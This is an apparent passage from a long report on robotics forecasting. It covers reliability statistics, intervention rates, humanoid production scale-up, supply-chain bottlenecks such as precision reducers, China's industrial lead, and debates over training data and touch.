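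Sporting contests are less useful for forecasting everyday work. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that two robots at this year's World Humanoid Robot Games ran the 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's world record time of 9.58 seconds. The 2025 winner took more than 20 seconds. This year's two robots stopped by slamming into a thick mat. Their speed is remarkable progress in running, but it is little evidence of whether a robot could carry soup across a kitchen.

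### What a run without failures proves

Most of these tests are too small to show that a robot is reliable enough for paid work. If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p shows that a robot with no failures in n trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

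| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

RoboDojo's ten trials per task and RoboColosseum's 25 are enough to find large differences between policies, but too few to distinguish a 90% reliable robot from a 99.9% reliable one.

A warehouse robot that makes 100 picks an hour would need to run for about three hours without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability, and about 30 hours, or 3,000 picks, to demonstrate 99.9%. For a five-minute task, such as folding a few towels, 3,000 trials would take 250 hours, plus the time to reset the scene. The trials must also vary, because 3,000 attempts with the same towel on the same table show only that the robot can fold that towel on that table.

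Small failure rates compound over long tasks. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each with 98% probability, it completes the whole chore only 67% of the time (0.98^20). To complete the chore 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step.

This assumes that one mistake ruins the task. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again does much better. If every failed step got one retry with the same 98% chance, the chore would succeed 99% of the time. But a robot that has just failed often fails again for the same reason. When the Shanghai group's robot made coffee, its ordinary policy recovered from failures at one filter-handling step in 14 of 100 trials. With an added component trained to use the history of the failed attempt, the robot recovered in 94.

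If a robot can retry each failed step once, a 14% recovery rate raises its overall success on the 20-step chore from 67% to about 71%, while a 94% recovery rate raises it to about 98%. Tests that stop at the first failure don't measure this ability to recover, so developers should report recovery rates separately.

### Records from working robots

Robots in commercial use produce far more trials than any laboratory. Three especially informative measures are how often people intervene, how long the robot works unattended and how much each finished task costs.

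The unit of an intervention rate matters because the same amount of help can be divided up in different ways. The laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners may have needed nearly five minutes of help an hour, which could be one long intervention or 58 interventions of five seconds each. One person could probably look after several robots that each needed one long intervention an hour, but a robot that needed 58 short ones would interrupt its attendant about once a minute.

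A robot can also make mistakes without anyone intervening. Nobody stepped in during DYNA's 24-hour napkin run, but the robot's success rate implies that about five napkins came out wrong. The run also doesn't establish that the robot can usually go 24 hours without help. By the same reasoning as for trials, the result is consistent with needing an intervention every eight hours on average.

The cost per finished task combines speed, reliability and human help:

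cost per task = (hourly cost of the robot + hourly cost of human help) / successful tasks per hour

Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour and successfully finishes 45 items in that time. If a worker who earns $30 an hour helps for six minutes of each hour, each item costs 18 cents. If the worker helps for 30 minutes, each item costs 44 cents. A cheaper robot could save at most 11 cents per item.

Field records have their own bias because companies decide where their robots work. A firm can lower its intervention rate by refusing difficult customers, and the rate can rise when the firm takes on new jobs, even if its robots are improving. To allow a fair comparison over time, the firm would have to publish the rate for the same kinds of job each year, with the number of attempts and a definition of an intervention. Few companies have a commercial reason to do this, although a large buyer could require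 it.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

For software, many AI forecasters use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, horizons were about five times shorter.

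An equivalent trend for robots would be very useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to several other areas, including self-driving, and found that together they pointed to a similar trend. But METR advised treating any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy, so the study is weak evidence about driving. Driving is also a navigation task, which limits what it can show about handling objects.

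The horizon means something different for driving. A two-hour programming task is usually harder than a ten-minute one because it involves more interdependent decisions, whereas a two-hour drive mostly gives more time for something to go wrong. If problems arrive at a steady average rate, the horizon can be calculated directly from the intervention rate. A car that needs help every 130 minutes on average has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, which sounds impressive. But its horizon at 99.9% reliability is less than eight seconds, so it is far too unreliable to drive alone.

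The time a person needs for a task is an even worse measure of its difficulty for a robot when the task involves handling objects, as Moravec's paradox predicts. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds, but Holson considered it hard enough for robots to put on his list. A delivery robot can make a half-hour trip without handling anything. In the BEHAVIOR contest, Larchenko's learned policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks but zero in tests of attaching a camera to a tripod, which takes a person very little time.

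It also isn't clear whether to time people controlling a robot or people working by hand. The human demonstrations in this year's BEHAVIOR contest last just under six minutes on average, but those people were controlling a simulated robot and would have been faster with their own hands. A time horizon based on teleoperation would therefore be longer than one based on ordinary human work, even though the robot's ability would be the same.

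These objections apply to a single time horizon for all physical work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For example, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that AI systems scored a little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, at a time when AI could retrieve information from texts that would take people days to read.

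Within one family of tasks, length can still be a useful scale. Tidying 30 toys is harder than tidying three, and a robot's results at each length would show whether its errors build up. It would probably be better to measure length in steps than in the minutes a human would need, because each step is another chance to drop something. In RoboColosseum, success fell steeply as people's difficulty ratings rose, which suggests that people can judge difficulty to some extent when asked directly.

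### No natural unit of performance

The lack of a measure is a problem for policy as well as forecasting. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a plan to slow AI's growth through tradable limits on computing power. Governments could write such limits because chip speed can be measured in calculations per second. In its list of open questions, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* notes that robots have no comparable "natural notion of performance to cap".

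A robot's strength, reach, speed, precision and battery life can each be measured, but they don't add up to one quantity. A new AI model can also make the same machine far more capable overnight. RoboColosseum's results suggest that the software can't be measured on a single scale either, because the models didn't finish in roughly the same order on all four robots.

The best substitute may be an index like those used for prices. Statisticians can't compare bread with haircuts directly, so they track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. A robot index could use a fixed set of tasks and report how many hours of human work a robot replaces per hour, after subtracting the time people spend helping it. The result would depend on the tasks chosen. It would already be high for a set made up mostly of warehouse work, but near zero for household repairs. The index would therefore be a poor basis for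 a legal limit, because manufacturers would argue over which tasks to include. A forecaster who published the tasks and their weights could still use it to track change from year to year.

### How to read a demonstration video

Until such records exist, much of the public evidence about new robots will be videos made by the companies that build them. These questions can help readers judge how much a video proves.

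- **Who was in control?** Look for a statement that the whole task was autonomous, and check whether anyone gave instructions along the way. Even at the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to one of the technology partners, only a little over 40% of events required full autonomy.
- **Is it one continuous shot at normal speed?** Cuts can hide failures and human help. If the playback speed isn't stated, people walking past or water pouring in the background can give it away.
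- **How many attempts were there?** A single success shows that the task is possible. A success rate needs the number of trials, including the failed ones.
- **Had the robot practised with these objects in this room?** If the company doesn't say that they were new, assume that they weren't.
- **Where does the task begin and end?** Someone may have opened the drawer, turned the handle toward the robot or peeled the vegetables before filming started.
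- **What happens after a mistake?** A video in which the robot drops something and picks it up again can be better evidence than a flawless one.

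## How fast could robot production grow, and which countries control it?

A robot that could do most manual work would change little until factories had built millions of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for Epoch AI how long that would take. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots and AI far more capable than people, either of which could speed up the expansion.

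### The 2025 baseline

The table starts from 2025 output and the growth trend since 2022. The fourth column continues each trend for six years, and the last column gives Denain and Rivière's published naive extrapolation.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | 2031 output at that rate | Published figure for 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 65 million | 75 million |
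| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million | 24 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 950,000 | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 108 million | 593 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 73 million | 312 million |

If humanoid output doubles every six months, it grows 4,096-fold in six years, to 65 million. The published figure of 75 million is close to this, and a doubling time of 5.9 months would explain the difference. The published figures for drones and wheeled robots are four to just over five times higher than their doubling times imply. They must be based on faster growth or on something other than a year's output, so forecasters shouldn't reuse them without checking.

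Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend either. Doubling output is much easier at a few hundred robots than at 500,000. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and those uses seem unlikely to absorb 65 million a year. The trend is still some evidence of future growth, because makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable. Customers use those robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600.

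Robotic arms show how slowly a mature market can grow. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics forecasts that yearly installations of industrial robots will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, yearly installations would double about every ten years.

### Has the humanoid trend continued in 2026?

If humanoid output had kept doubling every six months, it would reach 64,000 this year. The market research firm Counterpoint also put the 2025 total at 16,000, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, so its newer counts can be used to check that pace. Counterpoint Research (2026) recorded more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of this year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000,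 according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and the doubling time will have lengthened to just under seven months.

Other counts are very different. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a rival firm's estimate of 19,100 shipments for the first half of the year and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure above 40,000.

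The International Federation of Robotics has the lowest count, about 7,000 for all of 2025. It leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The federation's own announcement, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size robots taller than 140 centimetres, which probably excludes many of the small humanoids that performers and researchers buy. The highest Chinese figure for 2026 puts half a year's output at nearly six times the federation's total for 2025, but much of that difference comes from the change of definition.

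### How much a surge in demand could speed up production

Denain and Rivière then estimate how much robot production would accelerate if robots suddenly became useful for a huge range of work. They base the estimate on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Each multiplier below is the factor by which output grew in a year, so 2 means output doubled.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
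| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted-by-video drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

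Denain and Rivière use a range of multipliers from 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases. Quadruped output now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, a doubling time of about seven months, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1, or about five months. Denain and Rivière round this to five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get 10 to 16 months.

The range leaves out the fastest and slowest cases, and this choice matters because over three years an acceleration of 1.2 multiplies output by a further 1.7, while 2.2 multiplies it by almost 11. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Demand for robots that could replace human labour might be far stronger than demand for tanks, but a wartime government can order car makers to switch products.

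They suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, after humanoid growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Factories would by then be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. That is consistent with this year's output of 54,000, which would reach 216,000 after two doublings. Three years of wartime-style growth would then raise production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

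### How long it takes to build the factories

That calculation leaves out the time needed to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be ready in six to nine months with unlimited funding. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing plant is faster. Ford switched one in Louisville from combustion to electric cars in eight to ten months.

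A 15-month lead would be large in a market that doubled every six months, because Chinese factories would have increased their output almost sixfold by the time Western ones opened. But most of that lead would disappear if Western firms converted car plants and could get the parts.

Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make humanoids using RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in Oregon. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it can reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

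These figures may be too low. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on output rising at least 12-fold in the same building. The factory plans to employ 500 people. With the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière point out that larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but to stay within the estimate they would have to need less than a sixth as many. Even 800,000 workers would be possible to find for a product in such demand, though training them would take time.

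### The gears that limit humanoid production

The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect the supply. Batteries, bearings and wiring are also plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

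The basic humanoid in Epoch's calculation has six planetary reducers, mostly in weight-bearing joints such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Each humanoid also has four cycloidal reducers, used in elbows for example, and the 2 million made each year are also enough for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of strain wave gears, which are compact enough for wrists and fingers, would be enough for about a million.

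These ceilings assume that humanoid makers could buy the world's entire supply of reducers. Industrial arms and other machines need them too, so the real limits are lower, and better hands would lower them further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If that number rose from 22 to 66 and all the added reducers were strain wave gears, today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids.

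VerWey cites financial analysts who disagree that reducers are the main bottleneck. They think that only planetary roller screws and certain touch and force sensors can't yet be mass-produced. By Epoch's figures, current supplies of roller screws and torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 to 1.5 million humanoids, so these parts would soon limit production even if the reducer shortage were solved. VerWey also notes that robot makers use few standard parts. A supplier may have to make many different products in small numbers, so a worldwide total overstates how many suitable reducers any one maker can buy.

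Reducers should be much easier to scale up than computer chips, because their parts need to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans. If demand surged, they think supply could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### What factories could produce by the end of 2030

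Combining the limits gives the following yearly production rates for the end of 2030, three years after the surge begins.

| Robot | From wartime growth rates | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

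Epoch's humanoid estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because firms would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts. They are still higher than ordinary market forecasts. IDC (2026) expects about 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Reuters. Neither forecast necessarily conflicts with Epoch's estimates, which apply only if robots become extremely useful by the end of 2027.

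Even 10 million humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Robots could therefore do most manual labour by 2030 only with something that Denain and Rivière left out, such as robots that greatly speed up their own production. They could take over the work that sustains today's AI systems much sooner. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people do this work, a few years of production at 10 million robots a year could replace a large part of it, provided that the robots were good enough.

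### A billion robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher estimate. He estimates that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year in under five years. He starts from the weight of the cars made worldwide each year, which is about 135 billion kilograms (90 million cars at roughly 1,500 kilograms each). A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that conversion is 50% efficient, which leaves about 840 million.

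Weight is a poor measure of the work involved, because a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. An estimate based on floor space is about a tenth of Todd's. By Epoch's figures, car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so making 90 million cars a year takes around 900 million square feet. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, the same buildings would make about 80 million a year. The true figure could be higher, since a redesigned factory might fit many more small robots into the same space than RoboFab plans to.

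The supply of parts is a bigger problem. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current output. To get there in five years, suppliers would have to multiply production by about 4.6 every year. American synthetic rubber production grew about that fast during World War II, but it started from almost nothing and took four years to build up. Humanoid production would have to grow even faster, about ninefold a year from the 2025 level.

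Batteries look like less of a constraint. According to VerWey, a humanoid typically carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours of batteries, so a billion humanoids would need 2 to 4 billion kilowatt-hours, or one to two times the world's yearly battery output. Some critics of the estimate have suggested that lithium production would have to rise tenfold. That seems too high, especially if factories stopped making electric cars and their batteries could be used in robots.

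Wear limits how many robots are working at any time. A robot that runs 20 hours a day for three years accumulates about 22,000 hours of use, enough time for a car averaging 45 miles an hour to travel nearly a million miles. Producing a billion robots a year can sustain a workforce of 3 billion if each robot lasts three years, but no more than a billion if each lasts one year, with all production eventually going into replacements.

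Todd presents his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they show that the world has enough metal and industrial capacity for a very large robot industry. They are much weaker evidence for the five-year timeline. Timothy B. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots fits the supply of parts better, unless AI or the robots themselves speed up production.

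### What production figures say about ability

Most humanoids sold so far don't have to do a job well. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore received roughly 4,000 robots, some of which are in trials. IDC estimates that over 85% of deployments are in performance, education, data collection and guided tours, which leaves less than 15% for all other uses, including factories and warehouses.

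Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". Even a robot that only dances needs motors, balance and a reliable supply of parts, so humanoid shipments are good evidence that firms can make the robots cheaply, but not that the robots can manipulate objects.

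The share of robots that goes to factories and warehouses is more informative than the total. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. The comparable share in early 2026 was about 18%, so the share would have to quadruple. That increase, together with repeat orders from the same customers, would be much better evidence of useful skills than another record year for shipments.

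Robot orders can grow because of subsidies. Some Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoids, according to *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. Subsidized buyers have less reason to check that the robots work than buyers who pay full price.

### China's share of the industry

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That was 59% of the world total and about nine times as many as the United States, which came second with almost 38,500. Japan installed 36,200, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's electronics industry installed 96,400.

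These totals partly reflect how much China manufactures. Some other countries have more robots per worker. South Korea has 1,066 per 10,000 manufacturing employees and Germany has 469, compared with a world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The Robot Report, using the federation's earlier figures, put China at 166, behind the United States, which ranked eighth. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review had ranked China ahead of the United States for 2022. China kept installing far more robots than any other country, so the reversal probably comes from a change in how statisticians count Chinese workers.

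China's lead is largest in humanoids. Its makers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). AgiBot shipped 9,700 in those six months and Unitree shipped over 7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in all of 2025. Figure has since raised its production rate from one robot a day to one an hour, which would be almost 9,000 a year if the line ran nonstop. When it announced the new rate, it had delivered just over 350 of the model it was producing.

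Control of the parts is more divided. MERICS reports that 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components are Chinese, but a few specialists elsewhere make parts that are hard to replace. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning. A Chinese assessment cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

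Most leading Chinese humanoid makers also use chips or software from the American company Nvidia, and the same assessment gives the United States an A for computing. But China dominates the mining and processing of the rare earths used in the strong magnets inside robot motors, according to the Stanford review. Each country could therefore disrupt the other's robot industry, and neither could easily replace everything it buys abroad.

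### Government strategies

China has had a national robotics strategy for ten years. Its new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robots at the centre of the industrial system and directs AI research toward physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). MERICS describes a goal of doubling the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2030. The government has set aside a trillion yuan, about €120 billion, to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Cities run large centres that gather training data for robot start-ups.

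The United States has relied more on private investment. In June 2026 the International Federation of Robotics was still contrasting China's national robotics strategy with American industry's calls for one. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, outlined a possible U.S. strategy in its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*. The memo recommends tax credits for buying robots and making their parts, a shared store of industrial training data, and a network of factories that could switch to military production. It also recommends restricting Chinese components and American investment in Chinese robot firms.

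### Should governments treat robotics as a race?

SCSP argues for a race because it fears that the United States could come to depend on China for robots, as it already does for commercial drones. Robots bring cameras and network connections into factories and power plants, and a hostile government might use them for spying or sabotage. Industrial capacity also matters in a war, and the country with more robot factories could expand production sooner. The case for a race would be much stronger if an industrial explosion began.

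But the usual measures exaggerate China's gains. Shipping dancing robots doesn't make a country more powerful. In factories, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has said that China's humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans". MERICS cites a calculation that a humanoid would pay for itself at a price of 160,000 yuan, twice a worker's yearly wage of 80,000, but typical industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. If a humanoid worked the same hours as a person at half the efficiency, the break-even price would fall to 80,000 yuan.

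Many Chinese makers are also losing money in a price war, although Unitree is an exception. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree's profit more than tripled in the first nine months of the year, to 387 million yuan. Rapid automation could also hurt Chinese workers. MERICS cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, in a country where nearly 300 million migrant workers have little social protection.

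A race could also work against American aims. SCSP wants firms to adopt robots faster and to stop using Chinese parts, but banning those parts would make robots scarcer and more expensive in the short run. SCSP proposes a shared market with allies such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal is convincing for screws and precision gears, which those countries already make well, but less so for magnets as long as China processes most of the rare earths.

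There is therefore a stronger case for securing a few critical parts than for matching China's robot count. A government could measure its exposure by estimating how many months its robot makers could keep producing if Chinese magnets, motors and reducers stopped arriving. That estimate would be more useful than the number of humanoids shipped, and it would become urgent if robots started doing essential work.

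## Would much better AI models solve robotics?

Factories could build millions of humanoids and still find few buyers if the robots can't do much. Many forecasters expect very capable AI to solve that problem quickly, while several prominent roboticists expect it to take much longer. Four views stand out:

- Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that robot bodies are already good enough.
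- Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that robots lack training data. He is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that robots lack a sense of touch. Jenny Read (2024), in *Robotic Dexterity*, makes a broader case that hardware will become the limit. Read directs a robotics programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency.
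- Amelia Michael argues that progress in general AI has done little for robots so far but could suddenly do a lot.

These views overlap. Goldberg, for example, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. The disagreement is mainly about what would happen in the first few years after AI became much more capable.

### Operating a robot as a remote job

Binder argues that an AI system that had mastered all remote work would also have the skills to control a machine, because remote work includes jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Such machines already exist. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.

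An AI that can do every remote job can operate robots by definition, because controlling a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. But an AI could write software and prove theorems better than anyone and still be unable to do every remote job. A forecaster who predicts general AI from programming tests and then uses Binder's argument to predict robots is using "general" in two different senses.

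Binder's claim about bodies is easier to test. If a person can do a job through a robot, using only its cameras and grippers, then the robot's body is good enough for that job. If the robot then can't do the job alone, the problem is its control. Many robot training sets already contain this kind of evidence. For example, recordings of a teleoperator folding shirts show that the robot's arms can fold them. A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* noted that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so the reader thought that an AI no better at this than people would not deserve to be called the product of an intelligence explosion.

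When the operator fails, the test proves much less. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says operators usually lack force feedback at the wrists, fine control of separate fingers, and touch. An AI could read the robot's sensors directly and move each finger independently. Teleoperation therefore shows only a lower limit on what the robot's body can do.

Even a success leaves important questions open:

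- **Touch.** The operator may have succeeded because the job needs only sight, so folding a towel says little about finding a screw inside a wall.
- **Speed.** If a job takes 20 minutes through the robot and two by hand, the test doesn't show how much of the delay comes from the motors and how much from the operator.
- **Wear.** A successful afternoon can't reveal a gearbox that will fail after a month.
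- **Cost.** A hospital may pay for a surgical robot, but few households would pay as much for one that washes up.

Binder acknowledges that remote control has been worthwhile only where people couldn't be present. Teleoperation means paying for both a robot and its operator, so it usually costs more than a worker on site. Cheap AI control would remove the operator's wage.

Read objects to the test itself because the human brain is adaptable enough to compensate for clumsy hardware. An operator's success may therefore lead engineers to put ever more computing power into a problem that a better hand would make easy. Insects fly, forage and handle objects with about a million neurons, partly because their bodies have evolved to make control simpler.

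Read's objection is more about cost than possibility. He thought that relying on computing was becoming unsustainable as chip prices fell more slowly. But the cost of computing for robot control has recently fallen fast. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of using general AI models for each completed step of a robot task. The lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 between models released in July and September.

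### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg compares robot data with the text and images used to train large vision-language models, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he calculates, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

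The first figure is plausible. Language models train on trillions of words, and someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

The weak step in Goldberg's estimate is the assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. If collectors gathered one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, they would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years. If the amount grew tenfold every year, they would pass it in six years. Figure says it is adding 50,000 hours of recordings a day, which is about 2,000 times the rate Goldberg assumed. At that pace, Figure alone would collect 100,000 years of data in 48 years.

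But Figure is recording people, and Goldberg wants video combined with the robot's own motion commands. So whether the gap closes in years or decades depends on how well other data can substitute for robot data.

Simulation is one substitute. Goldberg agrees that it works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic roughness, which are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

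Video of people is another source of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is difficult, so researchers also make first-person recordings in which software can track the hands. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists collections of 829 hours, 1,362 hours and more than 20,000 hours.

The largest of these is the basis of the best reply to Goldberg so far. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by the chip company Nvidia, trained a robot model in three steps:

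1. The model learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the position of each person's wrists and fingers and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand.
2. It then trained on about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints.
3. For each final task, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe, it usually received 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

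The full method raised the average success rate by 54% over a model that skipped the first two steps. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold shirts from one robot demonstration and succeeded up to 88% of the time, though its earlier training had included folding.

Zheng and colleagues also found that each doubling of the video data reduced the model's prediction error by about the same amount, and that models with lower error performed better on real robots. Recordings of people can therefore replace some robot data. But the study covered only a little over four doublings, and reaching 100,000 years of video would take about 15 more doublings. The final tasks still needed robot demonstrations.

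There is plenty of human activity to record. The researcher Joel Jang points out that 8 billion people each have about 16 waking hours a day, and that 100 million hours of video would cover only about 150 lifetimes. He acknowledges that video doesn't capture everything.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and saving their data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. The company combined learning with conventional engineering, such as step-by-step motion planning, to make its machines reliable enough for customers. Its data already exceeds Goldberg's one-year baseline, but it is narrow, so sorting more parcels would teach a robot little about a task like buttoning a shirt.

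According to The Robot Report, roboticists are hotly debating whether to rely on more data or on this kind of engineering. A more basic question is whether robots need as much data as language models do. Goldberg's figure is the amount of data one successful method used, and Cotra expects future AI to learn physical skills from far less.

### Why robot models use so little computing power

If data is scarce, developers should have trouble making good use of more computing power. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with this. It compared 26 robot models tested on real handling tasks with the largest AI models of any kind, and found that in August 2025 the largest robot models typically used about 1% as much computing power for training.

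Epoch doubts that robot developers lacked access to chips, because many of the strongest robot models came from companies that also trained much larger models. It suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints made extra computing less useful.

The 1% figure includes the training of any language or vision model that the robot model was built on. The largest amount Epoch found for robotics training alone was about 10²³ calculations, roughly a five-thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

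This suggests robot progress could speed up abruptly. If good data became available, large AI companies could use chips they already had to train robot models with about 100 times as much computing power. Goldberg's gap might then close slowly for years, with a jump in robots' abilities near the end.

Epoch's data is more than a year old and leaves out some important models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because Epoch couldn't estimate how much computing power their training used. General models can now control robot arms, and Epoch's rule counts them as robot models when they do. Counting GPT-6 Astra this way closes the gap in computing power, but not necessarily the gap in ability.

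### Touch, strength and durability

Brooks argues that AI learned speech, images and text so well because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form people could understand. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks therefore thinks that companies training humanoids on video alone are collecting the wrong data.

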